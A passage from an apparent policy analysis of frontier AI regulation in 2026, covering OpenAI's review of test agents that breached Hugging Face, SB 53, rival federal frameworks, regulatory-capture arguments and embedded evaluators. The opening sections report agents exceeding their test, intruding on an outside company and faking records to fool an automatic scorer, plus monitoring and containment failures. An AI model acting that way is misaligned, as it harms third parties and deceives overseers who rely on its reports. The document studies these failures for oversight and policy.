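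OpenAI set the period under review and agreed with the reviewers on seven questions to investigate, all about the agents. The review did not cover the effectiveness of OpenAI's safeguards, the extent of the security damage, OpenAI's own investigation or its planned fixes. OpenAI could also redact non-public information, though the reviewers state that it removed nothing important to their conclusions except where they point out a redaction. They did not see OpenAI's own report before publication, and checking it was not part of their job. The review is therefore strong evidence of what the agents did between July 7 and 13, but it helps little in judging how OpenAI behaved.

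### What an accident proves that a test does not

In a staged test, the developer picks the task, the model and the number of attempts, and usually decides whether to publish. Nobody at OpenAI picked Hugging Face as a target, and Hugging Face had its own records and had already disclosed the attack. In the earlier worked example, much of the doubt about an announcement came from the 0.6 chance that a developer would announce a capability that wasn't real. The chance that a developer would falsely claim its agents broke into a named company is close to zero, because the company could deny it.

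The accident also provided evidence about how agents perform against active defenders, which the British government's simulated networks lacked. Hugging Face was a working business with a security team. The attack showed what the agents would do without being asked, whereas a hacking test mostly measures what a model can do when told to try.

But one accident doesn't show how often such attacks succeed. OpenAI had launched tens of thousands of agents, some with budgets large enough to run for days, and many had tasks with no solution. OpenAI later measured how often a model tried to compromise infrastructure during ExploitGym, and found that the rate could fall more than 100-fold when the model ran with the instructions and software that surround the public version of ChatGPT. OpenAI staged this test and has an interest in the result, so the figure calls for some caution. If it is even roughly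 right, though, the incident is a poor guide to how the public product behaves.

It's also unclear how well Hugging Face's defences worked. OpenAI credits Hugging Face with detecting and stopping the intrusion, but Wijk and colleagues attribute much of the drop in activity to agents reaching the end of their runs and finding little of use.

The accident could be evidence that AI agents have become dangerous, that OpenAI ran a careless test, or both. OpenAI calls it a "warning shot" for itself and for the world. The Next Web's *OpenAI wants California to toughen the AI law it once fought* reports that Anthropic and Meta disclosed similar breakouts within days, which suggests that the problem goes beyond OpenAI.

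OpenAI deserves some credit for its candour, more for describing the missed warnings in May than for admitting that the agents were its own. The admission was embarrassing but hard to avoid once Hugging Face was investigating, whereas outsiders would have struggled to find the missed warnings. But in its July 21 post, OpenAI also credited the models with "state-of-the-art cyber capabilities" and encouraged other defenders to apply for access to them. The Next Web quotes a cynical reading by Pranav Dixit of Business Insider, in which OpenAI gets to advertise how good its unreleased models are at hacking and then takes credit for slowing them down.

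### SB 53 and the request to extend it

OpenAI wanted to tighten SB 53, the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, which California enacted in September 2025. AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025) reproduces the law, which defines a frontier model as one trained with more than 10^26 computing operations. A "large frontier developer" is a company that trains such models and, with its affiliates, had more than $500 million in revenue in the previous calendar year.

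Large developers must publish and follow a framework for assessing and reducing catastrophic risks. They must summarise their risk assessments when they release a new model, and regularly send the state's Office of Emergency Services a summary of the risks from models they use internally. Every frontier developer, whatever its revenue, must report a "critical safety incident" within 15 days. If it discovers an imminent risk of death or serious injury, it must tell an appropriate authority within 24 hours.

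The definition of such an incident is narrow. Most of it requires death, injury or harm from a catastrophic risk, which the law defines as a risk of killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people or causing over $1 billion in damage. It also covers a model that deceives its developer to get around controls, but only if the deception demonstrates materially increased catastrophic risk and happens outside a test designed to elicit it. The Next Web, citing Politico, reports that the July attack fell outside the law's disclosure rules. A lawyer could perhaps have argued that the attack qualified, but the reviewers found that the agents faked records to fool an automatic scorer and only rarely seemed to intend to deceive people.

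Much also depends on how each developer interprets its own framework under the law. In February, Fortune (2026) reported a watchdog's claim that OpenAI had violated SB 53 when it released GPT-5.3-Codex. OpenAI replied that the safeguards in question applied only to models capable of long-range autonomy, and that this model lacked it. OpenAI had also conceded that it had no definitive way to measure such autonomy.

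OpenAI made its August request in a LinkedIn post quoted in Engadget's *OpenAI calls for California to strengthen its AI safety laws*. It wanted the law to require monitoring of frontier models "under training or evaluation" for conduct that could get past an outside party's security and compromise that party's confidential information. It also wanted stronger cybersecurity throughout development to stop models from circumventing a developer's internal controls.

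The quoted wording doesn't specify which companies the new duties would apply to. If legislators applied them only to large developers, only companies above the revenue threshold would have to comply. If they applied them to all frontier developers, as with incident reports, a start-up with plenty of investment but little revenue might have to comply too.

OpenAI was already doing much of what it asked for. Before July, it had monitored many training runs but not the tests in which the attack began. On August 26, five days after the request, it announced that it now required monitoring of the written reasoning of models at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol in all tool-using evaluations and reinforcement learning (training that rewards a model for completing tasks). It gave no figure for the cost.

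A proposal that matches existing practice is only weak evidence of self-dealing, and people outside OpenAI wanted something similar. Hugging Face's chief executive had called on August 3 for a law forcing AI companies to disclose hacks by their agents. Nathan Calvin, a lawyer at the advocacy group Encode who has criticised OpenAI's conduct over SB 53, welcomed the specific request. He pointed out that the idea that a model can be dangerous before release is still new to policymakers. OpenAI made the request in the last days of the legislative session, and Politico reported that it was unclear whether the changes could pass in time.

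### The cyber-defence letter and Daybreak

By late August OpenAI had also published *A call for collective action on cyber defense*, a non-binding open letter. The security vendor SOCRadar had summarized it by August 28 in *OpenAI Urges Cyber Defense Against AI Threats* (2026). The letter asks every organization to make cyber defence an immediate priority. It asks governments to fund that work and speed up programmes that give vetted defenders access to capable models, and AI companies to contribute access, money and training. Most of the cost would probably fall on governments and on organizations with old systems to repair.

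OpenAI already does some of what the letter asks of AI companies, and this work is also part of its business. Its Daybreak programme sells cyber models and related tools to defenders. Axios' *OpenAI gives cyber defenders a less-restricted new model* (2026) reported that on August 10, days after OpenAI said it was delaying its Astra model because of the model's hacking ability, the company offered vetted defenders a less restricted model called GPT-5.6-Cyber. The same day, OpenAI's *Putting frontier cyber models in more trusted hands* (2026) announced that partner security firms would build OpenAI's models into their own products. OpenAI's *Daybreak* page advertises $1 billion in credits, which, like Anthropic's $100 million, probably cost much less to provide than their face value.

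So OpenAI gains customers if the letter succeeds, even though the advice to patch old systems is sound. Chris Lehane, its chief global affairs officer, told the Guardian that defenders would need "really superior models" to fend off attacks from open-source ones. Hugging Face's experience doesn't fit his claim well, because when OpenAI got in touch, Hugging Face's security team was already containing the attack and using its own open-source models to reconstruct what had happened.

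### National rules and training guidelines

On September 9 OpenAI called for mandatory national rules. In *The AI policy window is open. We need to act*, Lehane (2026) calls on Congress to require testing, independent assessment, stronger cybersecurity and incident reports, in line with a blueprint OpenAI published in June. The rules would bind "the handful of well-resourced laboratories" at the frontier and exempt start-ups, small developers and researchers far behind it. Lehane doesn't estimate what compliance would cost.

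He also wants developers to monitor for misaligned behaviour. If their models circumvent an organization's security and materially access, alter or destroy protected systems or confidential information, he wants developers to notify that organization promptly in writing. The notice requirement would close the gap in SB 53 that the July attack exposed. OpenAI told Hugging Face about the attack voluntarily, and it already does much of the monitoring. A legal duty to accept independent assessment would constrain OpenAI more, because it set the terms for METR and Redwood and would presumably not set them for an assessor required by law.

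The international part is much less developed. Lehane promises to advocate compatible approaches to measuring capabilities, preserving human control and deciding when development should slow or stop. So far this is a non-binding aim, with no text that a government could adopt.

OpenAI's proposals of September 29 are more technical. The Indian Express reports that they are guidelines for reinforcement learning, covering alignment training, containment and monitoring. They recommend checking training data, attacking one's own test environments to find gaps, keeping tamper-proof records of what agents do, and pausing a run automatically when a monitor detects dangerous behaviour. The guidelines are voluntary and do not cover models in use, inside or outside the company. OpenAI describes them as best practices that reflect its current learning, and is still working on a framework to codify them.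 A developer that followed them would need engineers, computing power and reviewers. The only guide to how much is OpenAI's own costs so far, which it hasn't quantified.

### Would the rules protect OpenAI from competitors?

In the Fortune article *OpenAI asks for more regulation from California after its own cybersecurity incidents*, Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026) reports the argument that the August request would create a "moat". Darren Kimura, the chief executive of AI Squared, argued that monitoring technology, safety staff and review committees would cost smaller developers money and slow them down. He also said the protections might be needed anyway. His company specialises in AI control systems and might gain business from stricter rules, which makes his warning about their cost a bit more credible.

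OpenAI had made the same point when it wanted fewer state rules. In a post about its letter to Governor Newsom, OpenAI (2025) wrote, "Large firms can absorb those costs; early-stage teams often cannot." The letter, *Recognition of International and Federal AI Safety Frameworks for State Law Compliance* (Lehane, 2025), asked California to exempt smaller developers and to treat a company as compliant if it had signed the European Union's code of practice or a safety agreement with a US federal agency. OpenAI had just announced that it would sign the code and had committed to federal testing.

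Accounts differ on how hard OpenAI fought SB 53. Quiroz-Gutierrez writes that it lobbied against the law. The Next Web reports that OpenAI strongly opposed an earlier bill, which Newsom vetoed in 2024, and didn't support SB 53 until after he signed it. The 2025 letter doesn't name SB 53, but a state that followed its advice would have asked little of OpenAI beyond what the company had already promised elsewhere. The monitoring OpenAI proposed in 2026 also largely repeats what it had already promised. OpenAI may still have changed its mind for good reasons. Lehane wrote in September that the recent jump in capabilities had led OpenAI to back some bills it had earlier declined to endorse.

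Much of the moat argument fails for start-ups because of SB 53's thresholds. Most of the law's requirements apply only to developers that exceed both a revenue threshold and a computing threshold (Carnegie Endowment, 2025), and outside analysts estimated at the time that only a few models exceeded the computing threshold. A company with $40 million in revenue that adapts someone else's model would have no obligations under the extended law. Kimura's argument mostly depends on California later applying the rules to more companies, or on the drafting question about frontier developers with little revenue.

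The argument is stronger for mid-sized rivals just above the revenue threshold, because they probably need committees and legal teams nearly as large as those of bigger companies. But the computing power needed for monitoring should rise with the amount of training a company does, so that part of the burden would fall most heavily on the largest developers.

OpenAI says it paused reinforcement learning for two weeks on the latest models it intended to release, and that its largest planned run was still on hold in late August. It described the engineering work as coming "at significant cost and delays to frontier research". These losses make its concern more believable, but they include the cost of cleaning up after its own failure, so they are a poor estimate of what the rule would cost other developers. A developer without such an accident would pay only for the monitoring and security.

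OpenAI has also already spent much of this money, so a law would now add less to its costs than to those of a large rival that hasn't done the same work. That could be a reason for suspicion, but it could also be the best argument for the law. If careful developers lose ground to careless ones, a safety rule should partly serve to raise the careless ones' costs. A Google DeepMind employee quoted by The Next Web doubted that xAI, another large developer, would ever slow down voluntarily. The case for the law depends on whether the required monitoring works, since that is how the public would benefit.

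### Whether the remedies fit the failure

The newsletter AI Central argues that the remedies proposed after the attack don't address its cause. It quotes Dan Guido of the security firm Trail of Bits, who called the episode "a containment failure with the safeties turned off". It says that testing standards, audits and incident reports create paperwork that large companies can afford, but don't deal with how developers isolate their agents, repair their infrastructure or run hacking tests.

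This is unfair to the August request, which asked for monitoring during tests and for security that would stop models from circumventing internal controls. It is partly fair to the September call for national rules, which includes monitoring and cybersecurity but gives few details about either. The voluntary training guidelines contain the measures that best match the failure, such as having developers attack their own test environments and keep tamper-proof records. Legislators would have to make those measures mandatory themselves or trust developers to follow them.

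Some causes of the attack would remain even with good monitoring. An OpenAI team saw the agents' messages in late May, but the warning did not reach the people who needed it. OpenAI now expects staff to pause the relevant activity if they can't establish within 30 minutes that a severe alert is false, but it did not include such a duty in its August request or in Lehane's September call. The test also contributed. Before the incident, OpenAI's models had never solved 198 of ExploitGym's 898 tasks, and those 198 made up 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on the message board. Researchers quoted in Axios' *AI's agent containment problem is getting harder* (2026) warn that better security controls alone won't prevent similar incidents as agents improve.

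The best evidence for the monitoring requirement is OpenAI's estimate that its current system would have alerted security staff more than a day before the agents breached Hugging Face. But OpenAI also reports that it used what it learned from the investigation to improve its monitors. If the estimate relies on those improvements, the system may do worse on a different kind of incident. METR and Redwood could have tested this, but the effectiveness of OpenAI's safeguards was outside their scope. They confirmed that the agents were dangerous, but OpenAI has so far published only its own tests of the monitoring that it wants California to require.

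## The federal frameworks proposed by OpenAI and Anthropic

OpenAI and Anthropic had each published a plan for federal law by the time OpenAI asked California to tighten SB 53. OpenAI released *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) on June 2, and Anthropic released its Advanced AI Framework (2026) on June 10. Both are outlines, not draft bills. Federal legislation had largely stalled by the end of November, according to *Anthropic CEO names 5 principles for AI rules as Democrats eye oversight* (Stanton, 2026), though that could change when Democrats take control of both houses of Congress in January.

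Anthropic justified its plan partly with its own demonstration. *Policy on the AI Exponential*, an accompanying essay by its chief executive, Dario Amodei, calls Mythos Preview perhaps the most emblematic evidence that AI's power and risks are now undeniable. Amodei had previously favoured laws that mainly required developers to disclose their safety practices, but he now wanted binding rules.

| Provision | OpenAI | Anthropic | Likely effect |
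|---|---|---|---|
| Coverage | "Large frontier developers" and the most capable models, with no figures | Developers that train models with more than 10^25 computing operations and either earn over $500 million a year from AI or spend over $1 billion a year on AI research | Both plans cover their authors and aim to spare small firms, but OpenAI leaves the cutoff open |
| Testing | The developer, then a federal agency before public release, plus periodic reviews by certified private assessors | The developer, plus at least one independent evaluator, with a government agency as a possible later substitute | Restrains both companies, and costs a newly covered rival proportionately more |
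| Power to block a release | None | Optional, with several versions for legislators to choose from | OpenAI stays free to release; Anthropic may not |
| Late tests | The developer may release without penalty | No deadline for the tester, and a missing evaluation is a violation | OpenAI's rule favours whoever wants to release; Anthropic's could hurt firms that struggle to find an evaluator |
| Audits | Yearly compliance audit by a third party that the developer retains | No separate audit; the developer certifies its own compliance | OpenAI's rule restrains its author more |
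| Measurements | The agency, working with developers and others | Each developer describes its own methods, and an evaluator criticises them | Both leave key terms for firms to help define |
| Liability | Accountability for severe harms and no "blanket safe harbors" | Compliance gives no immunity under state law | Anthropic's wording is more definite, but neither plan creates a new right to sue |
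| State law | A federal framework replaces state laws on the same risks | Replacement only if the federal law is strict enough, and only in narrow areas | OpenAI's rule relieves every national developer, large or small |

### Who could stop a release

OpenAI wants Congress to strengthen the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), a Commerce Department body that tests models that developers submit voluntarily. Once CAISI has enough staff and expertise, it would have to evaluate the most capable models before public release. OpenAI says CAISI should recommend safeguards but not approve or block releases. The developer would make the release decision, publish the findings and explain how it responded to them.

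Khan (2026) examined the plan provision by provision for the Institute for Security and Technology, a policy research group. Her markup has the same title as OpenAI's document, *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI*. She concludes that a mandatory test is closer to advisory in practice if it can't stop a release. She thinks publicity and the threat of later liability would be workable for most risks but are weakest for catastrophes, because paying damages afterwards doesn't undo the harm. She also sees a legitimate reason for the design, which is to avoid placing a single government censor between a company and release.

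The rule on late tests weakens the requirement further, because it lets developers release a model if CAISI misses the deadline. If, to use invented figures, CAISI could finish 20 evaluations a year and developers submitted 30 models, ten could be released without its evaluation. Developers also decide how many models they submit and when. A House discussion draft by Representatives Obernolte and Trahan implied funding of about $100 million a year for CAISI, but Khan expects the main shortage to be expert staff, because industry pays them more. OpenAI has a reasonable case for some deadline, since an agency that could delay forever could in effect block a release. Khan suggests a time-limited extension instead, which would cap the delay without automatically allowing release when CAISI has a backlog.

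In one respect, OpenAI's plan would give the government less power than it already used informally. According to the Economic Security Project, an advocacy group, a June executive order set up voluntary government access to new models for up to 30 days before release. OpenAI complied when the government asked it to delay the full rollout of GPT-5.6.

Amodei's essay compares frontier models to aircraft and argues that the government should be able to block or reverse the release of a model that fails its tests. Anthropic's framework recommends penalties for false statements and protection for whistleblowers under any design, but it lists the power to block releases only among "possible approaches" and says legislators could start with something lighter.

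In the main version, an agency could act if the developer had not completed the required reports or evaluation, or if the evaluator was unqualified, had a conflict of interest, or had too little time or access. It could also act if the developer's risk assessment or the outside evaluation found a significant risk of catastrophic harm. The agency could then seek fines, stop the developer from releasing more models until it fixed the problem and, in extreme cases, restrict models already in use.

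Anthropic also lists ways to keep the agency from overreaching, including making it go to court for any remedy and forbidding it from acting on its own assessment of risk. If Congress adopted the second limit, the agency could stop a properly documented but dangerous model only after the developer or its evaluator had reported the danger. The choice of evaluator would therefore matter a great deal, and by default the developer would make it. Anthropic recognises that developers may shop for lenient evaluators, and suggests that the government could rate evaluators and assign the best ones at random.

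The framework is weaker than the comparison with aircraft suggests, though it would restrain Anthropic more than OpenAI's plan would restrain OpenAI. The limits on the agency also protect Anthropic from a hostile administration. Anthropic soon had reason to want that protection, because Mythos and Fable were offline for 18 days over the summer before the Commerce Department lifted export controls on them.

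Anthropic has since called for further requirements. On November 30, Amodei (2026) set out principles for legislation in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*. According to Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown, Experts and Lawmakers Warn*, they include government authority to block models that independent testing finds unsafe, risk assessments before a company trains a model or uses it internally, and a possible wait of 60 to 90 days before a powerful new model could help develop its successor. The wait would slow Anthropic's own development, since AI models already write most of the code at major AI companies. But a rule that slows every developer equally would also preserve the leading developer's advantage.

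### Where the threshold sits

OpenAI says that its plan should not create unnecessary barriers for start-ups or lock today's industry structure into law. Khan replies that the document includes no means of ensuring this. Start-ups would face the audits and tests once they reached the frontier, and how much of a barrier these would be depends on where the threshold is set and who pays. OpenAI specifies neither, although the state laws it wants to build on have their own thresholds.

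Anthropic's figures make its plan easier to judge. A start-up with $100 million in revenue that spent $600 million a year on research would be exempt, however large its models. The rules would apply to it once its research spending passed $1 billion. If compliance then cost $20 million a year, the invented figure used earlier for a testing regime, it would add about 2% to that budget. This is a real burden, but it seems unlikely to keep such a company out of the market.

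The Carnegie Endowment (2025) had argued a year earlier that a frontier AI law should cover large developers rather than particular models or uses. Anthropic's plan mostly does this, with model size as an extra condition. Its compute threshold is a tenth of SB 53's, but the plan excludes small firms mainly through its financial test. Anthropic also wants an agency to review the criteria every year with advice from industry and others, so the exemption could shrink or grow after Congress passes the law.

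### Measurements that do not exist yet

Khan's most damaging finding is probably that OpenAI's plan gives priority to recursive self-improvement, in which AI speeds up the development of AI, while OpenAI concedes that policymakers have no reliable way to measure progress toward it. There is also no agreed test for loss of control, another of the plan's main risks. OpenAI proposes that CAISI develop measurement methods with frontier developers, academics and national security agencies, and developers would supply many of the measurements.

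Khan accepts that the agency needs the developers' knowledge. But she worries that whoever defines the benchmark for self-improvement also defines what counts as dangerous, so a neutral statute that relied on benchmarks written by industry would in effect be an industry regime. She wants published methods and independent validation, and she wants the public body to control the final text. OpenAI also never defines "severe risk", although its rules for evaluations, whistleblowers and liability depend on the term. Such gaps can last for years. Congress passed a law on reporting cyber incidents in 2022, and four years later the incidents that companies must report still had no settled definition.

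Anthropic's framework doesn't solve this problem either. Each developer describes how it evaluates the listed risks, and the agency's power to act depends on a "significant risk of catastrophic harm", which Anthropic doesn't quantify. The evaluator is a stronger check because it would see the unredacted risk report and say publicly whether it disagreed with the conclusions or thought the redactions unjustified. Khan finds no such check in OpenAI's plan, where the developer would write its own framework and report and choose what to redact. The yearly audit would test only whether the developer had followed the framework.

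On audits, though, OpenAI's proposal is stricter than Anthropic's. Anthropic would let developers certify their own compliance, with civil penalties for material misrepresentation. Khan raises the common objection that an auditor depends on the company that hires and pays it. She also questions the need for a private audit market, since there are only about five frontier developers and the government could probably test their models itself, sooner and more independently. Anthropic says that a government agency would ideally do this work. OpenAI also wants government testing, but it assumes that CAISI will certify private firms for the periodic assessments.

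Neither company's proposed rule on incident reports would clearly have covered the year's best-known failure, the attack on Hugging Face a month later. OpenAI proposed reports of incidents "involving deployed models", but the agents that attacked Hugging Face were still being tested. Anthropic's definition closely follows SB 53's and has much the same gap. OpenAI's later proposals partly corrected the problem. The developers knew more about these agents than anyone else did and still left this gap, which is a reason not to defer too much to a developer's expertise when drafting a law.

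Both plans also limit the developers' safety duties to catastrophic risks. Khan calls this choice in OpenAI's plan defensible and convenient. It focuses on the worst outcomes but leaves out privacy, discrimination, fraud and job losses, which drive most AI regulation and impose continuing costs on companies that sell AI products.

### Liability, state law and favours to large developers

OpenAI wants to preserve accountability for severe harms. Khan describes this as a stance rather than a standard, because it doesn't say who could sue, how careful a developer must be, or whether following the federal rules would count as a defence. Anthropic addresses only the last of these. Under its proposal, compliance would give a developer no immunity and no presumption against liability under state law, which goes against Anthropic's own commercial interest. Anthropic would also scale civil penalties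 with global revenue, so the largest firms would pay the most.

The two plans differ most on state law. OpenAI proposes that Congress adopt the common parts of the California, New York and Illinois laws and then override state laws on the same risks, an approach it calls "reverse federalism". In July, *The US is advancing AI safety through state and federal action* (Lehane, 2026) presented the three states' laws as progress toward a common baseline.

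A single national rule would spare small developers as well as OpenAI the cost of meeting several sets of requirements. But Congress could override state law at once, while CAISI would need years to develop its tests. Khan warns that the state laws could be gone before the federal system works. OpenAI says that the override should come with a comprehensive framework "in place", but Congress can enact a framework long before anyone can carry it out.

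Anthropic opposes any federal override of state laws unless the federal law meets or exceeds the strongest measures in Anthropic's own framework. Even then, it would preserve state authority outside a few specific functions. This position exposes Anthropic to more state rules and lawsuits than OpenAI's approach would, but it also makes a company's policy document the standard for an adequate federal law.

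Some less prominent provisions would give large developers new legal protections. OpenAI asks for "legal certainty" so that developers can share threat intelligence, evaluation methods and best practices. Khan reads this as a request for protection from antitrust law. Existing protections for sharing information about cyber threats mostly cover narrow technical data. Competitors who discuss evaluation methods and best practices could also end up agreeing on when to release models. Anthropic wants similar protection for sharing defensive research and vetting practices, and antitrust exemptions for intelligence about biological threats.

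Anthropic also wants developers to warn the government and one another about distillation attacks, in which someone trains a cheaper model on the outputs of a more capable one. These warnings could keep dangerous abilities from spreading, and would also protect Anthropic's investment from imitators. OpenAI would bar federal agencies from using frontier models that have not undergone a recognised evaluation. That is sensible, but Khan points out that it could leave the government buying from a short list of incumbents. These provisions probably deserve closer scrutiny than the testing duties from legislators concerned about conflicts of interest.

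### The case for regulatory capture

David Sacks made the best-known accusation while he was President Trump's AI czar, when the Washington Examiner quoted him as saying that "Anthropic is running a sophisticated regulatory capture strategy based on fearmongering." He returned to the subject in September 2026, after Amodei published the first part of *We Must Pace the Frontier*, which urged the leading developers to slow down together and admit outside evaluators. Sacks accused the companies of wanting to suspend antitrust law to form a cartel, and said that METR, the evaluator Amodei had named, was intertwined with Anthropic's investors and staff.

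The conservative commentator Erick Erickson expanded on this in a column for Townhall. He compared AI regulation to the Civil Aeronautics Board, which in 40 years never approved a new major airline. He argued that audits are another fixed cost that favours large companies, while liability grows with what a product does. In his essay, Amodei asked for audits and didn't mention product liability. Erickson also traced donations from Anthropic's investors to AI safety groups.

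The column ends with the disclosure that Anthropic's Claude wrote everything above it, with "only a few edits" from Erickson, and had concluded that the evidence looked like a campaign for regulatory capture. Claude's agreement carries little weight as an admission by Anthropic, because a chatbot can write a persuasive case from whatever threads a user asks it to connect. The column's arguments therefore have to be judged on their merits.

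Some of them apply poorly to the June texts. The Civil Aeronautics Board could refuse to let an airline compete, whereas neither plan requires a licence to enter the market. A power to block releases could have a similar effect if an agency used it to favour established firms, but Anthropic proposes that the agency treat equally capable models alike and that developers be able to challenge its decisions in court. The September essay did not address liability, but the June framework expressly preserves claims under state law.

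Erickson's argument about open-weight models is stronger. The developer of such a model publishes the numerical values that make it work, so anyone can run or modify it. He warns that Anthropic would pass a federal approval process based on model size but start-ups would not, and that Meta, with its open models, would be the competitor most at risk. He estimates that those models are about four months behind the best closed ones and expects them to catch up unless the government prevents it.

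If size were the only test, a small laboratory that published one large model could face the same process as Anthropic, with almost no revenue from the model to pay for it. Anthropic's financial test would exempt that laboratory but almost certainly still cover Meta, which made over $60 billion in profit last year and can afford the paperwork.

Meta would have difficulty passing the test in Anthropic's framework, which is whether a model is dangerous as deployed, "even taking active safeguards into account". A closed developer can filter requests, watch for misuse and withdraw a model, but users can strip the safeguards from an open-weight model, and nobody can recall it. Two equally capable models could therefore get different results, and the best open models might stay off the market while closed ones remained on sale. This would help Anthropic a great deal. It might also be justified,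 because the difference in control is real, but only if the danger from models at that level outweighs what people lose when they can't run and study them freely.

OpenAI's plan would restrict open-weight rivals much less, since CAISI could not stop their releases. Khan identifies a gap that would also favour them, because developers would have to report incidents involving deployed models but can't observe what happens to a model once they have published its weights.

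The American Conservative's *Dario Amodei's AI Cartel* allows that Amodei may have some benevolent intentions but argues that new firms would still struggle to meet the rules. This version of the capture argument is about the content of the rules, so evidence of his sincerity doesn't refute it.

### Are the warnings sincere?

Critics who accuse the companies of fearmongering doubt their sincerity. The best reply comes from the blogger Scott Alexander (2026), who points out in *AI Safety Is Not A Corporate Plot* that experts outside the companies are just as worried. He cites a 2024 survey by Grace and colleagues of 1,580 AI researchers who had presented at major conferences, most of them academics. Over half saw at least a 10% chance that AI would cause human extinction or a similarly permanent and severe loss of human power, and 72% wanted society to prioritize AI safety research more.

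Alexander also cites Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, who shared the 2018 Turing Award with Yann LeCun for their work on deep learning. Hinton worked at Google until 2023, so he is not a perfect example of an unaffiliated expert, but he left to warn about the dangers of AI. LeCun runs a $3 billion AI company and isn't worried, which shows that people with a commercial interest in AI can as easily be reassuring as alarmed.

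Some people who gave warnings risked or lost money by doing so. Daniel Kokotajlo left OpenAI in 2024 and refused to sign an agreement not to criticise it, although refusing could have cost him $2 million in shares. Jacob Coxon left Anthropic in September 2026, probably giving up millions. Their willingness to give up money is better evidence of belief than a chief executive's essay.

Alexander's other main argument is that the leaders were worried before they had companies to protect. In a debate in October 2013, when he did not work in technology, Amodei discussed the possibility that superintelligence could destroy humanity. In 2017, while working at OpenAI, he told the podcast *80,000 Hours* that he hoped AI organisations could learn to cooperate on safety as more of them joined the field. His call for developers to slow down together therefore draws on views he held before Anthropic existed.

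This is strong evidence that Amodei did not invent his fears to sell Claude or hold back competitors. Alexander goes further and calls all the stories about corporate motives, including regulatory capture, clearly false. His evidence doesn't rule out corporate influence on the proposed rules. A researcher who fears extinction may still think Anthropic's thresholds are wrong, and the survey had no questions about them. A founder who has worried since 2013 can also come to prefer the rules that suit his company without noticing that its interests influenced him.

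The timing of the warnings gives only a little more evidence. In *Anthropic and OpenAI sound alarm on AI safety*, an Associated Press report in the Los Angeles Times, PitchBook analyst Harrison Rolfes suggested that the companies were courting investors before their stock market listings and the midterm elections. He also thought that presenting themselves as the safest bet would help them win capital and computing power that smaller rivals needed, a competitive barrier that could form without any new law. In their defense, Anthropic said it had called for regulation for several years, and OpenAI pointed to its recent pause in training.

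Amodei made his stricter November proposals after the midterms and after Anthropic went public, at a valuation of about $1.5 trillion according to Hot Air's *Anthropic's Dario Amodei* (2026), a hostile blog post. The timing suggests that he was not only trying to impress investors before the listing, though a listed company still has a financial interest in its share price. Hot Air treats the new principles as part of the same scheme.

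### Who should write the rules

A middle view is that AI needs rules but the companies shouldn't be trusted to write them. Noah (2026), in *There's a Right Way to Regulate AI*, calls Trump a fool for saying that no regulation is needed, but warns against leaving the solution to Anthropic and OpenAI. This view doesn't depend on whether Amodei is sincere.

In the Associated Press report, Conrad Stosz, a former head of CAISI, said the companies were promising to set their own auditing terms and choose their own evaluators instead of asking for more CAISI oversight. This is a fair criticism of what they offered in September, but not of OpenAI's June plan, which would give CAISI a permanent role and make its tests compulsory. Stosz now works at an evaluation company, so he has some interest in who does the testing, although he was arguing for the government to do more.

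Other critics think the companies ask for too little. Kokotajlo told the Associated Press that the companies' talk dissipates the political will for stronger action. Representative Greg Casar answered Amodei's November essay by promoting a bill, written with Senator Bernie Sanders, that would ban AI too powerful for humans to control. Sacks would object to that bill even more strongly than to Anthropic's plan, but both camps suspect that the proposals serve the companies' own interests.

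A company's actions once a legislature takes up a bill may be more informative than its published plan. The New Republic's *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei Wants Us to Think He's Building a God* compares AI developers with oil companies. Before the 2021 climate talks in Glasgow, a few European producers published fairly plausible plans to scale back oil and gas, apparently because they feared that governments might require it. According to the article, governments never enforced a transition, the companies dropped most of their plans, and they lobbied throughout against laws they disliked. OpenAI, which was reluctant to support SB 53 until after it was signed, fits this pattern better than Anthropic, which supported the bill before it became law.

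Khan argues that policymakers need the ability to develop policy themselves, because a legislature that only ratifies a company's proposal is not really making a democratic decision. When a company presents a complete plan and warns that action is urgent, Congress is tempted to adopt the plan unchanged. The most important gaps for Congress to fill itself are the threshold missing from OpenAI's proposal, the definition of severe risk, and the tests for loss of control and self-improvement. But most of the people who know enough to write those tests have worked at the frontier developers. Khan considers a revolving door close to unavoidable and wants recusal rules and cooling-off periods for CAISI's staff. OpenAI recommends bringing AI researchers into CAISI for temporary tours of duty but proposes no such limits on them.

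## Outside evaluators admitted by the developers

An embedded evaluator is an outside organization that works inside a developer for weeks or months. Its staff read internal records, interview employees, run their own experiments and publish their conclusions. Outside tests used to be narrower. OpenAI told the Future of Life Institute (2025) in a survey that before releasing o3, it gave METR, Apollo Research and Pattern Labs early and near-final versions to test. Such testers can check what a model does, but they can't see which tests the developer ran and chose not to publish. An evaluator with access to the records could notice what is missing, as long as the developer doesn't choose which records it sees.

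### From a pledge to working terms

On September 12, 2026, in the essay where he urged developers to slow down together, Amodei committed Anthropic to admitting embedded evaluators. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, quickly promised that his company would do the same and give evaluators "employee-like access". Within days Anthropic announced its first partner, Faculty, part of the consulting firm Accenture. At the end of the month both companies signed the voluntary White House accord, in which they also pledged to work with "an independent external auditor or evaluator".

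The companies and the evaluators then had to agree on terms. Reuters reported in October that Anthropic and OpenAI had sought significant control over what reviewers could publish, because they feared leaks of trade secrets. Anthropic later became more open in the talks, according to a second Reuters story, carried by NDTV as *Anthropic Grants Outside Evaluator METR Employee-Level Access In AI Safety Push*. Each developer chose its own evaluators. On October 15 Anthropic announced in *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) that a team from METR had begun to receive employee-like access. On November 16 OpenAI announced four assessors: Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire.

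| Evaluator and developer | Task | Main limits |
|---|---|---|
| METR at Anthropic | Assess risks, incidents and safety practices | No access to customer data, legally privileged material or model architecture |
| SecureBio at Anthropic | Review the chemical and biological weapons chapter of a risk report | Needs Anthropic's approval to publish |
| Faculty at Anthropic | Evaluate models, attack them and check their behaviour | In October, less access and weaker publication rights than METR |
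| Apollo Research at OpenAI | Assess whether models could covertly work against their developer, and whether safeguards would notice | Four months, with staff contacts that OpenAI approves |
| METR at OpenAI | Look for misaligned behaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run | One training run, a narrower scope than METR had proposed |
| Transluce at OpenAI | Examine the quality and coverage of OpenAI's own alignment tests | Six weeks, and no publication of results about internal-only models |
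| Goodfire at OpenAI | Analyse the inner workings of models during training | Works mainly for OpenAI's own researchers |

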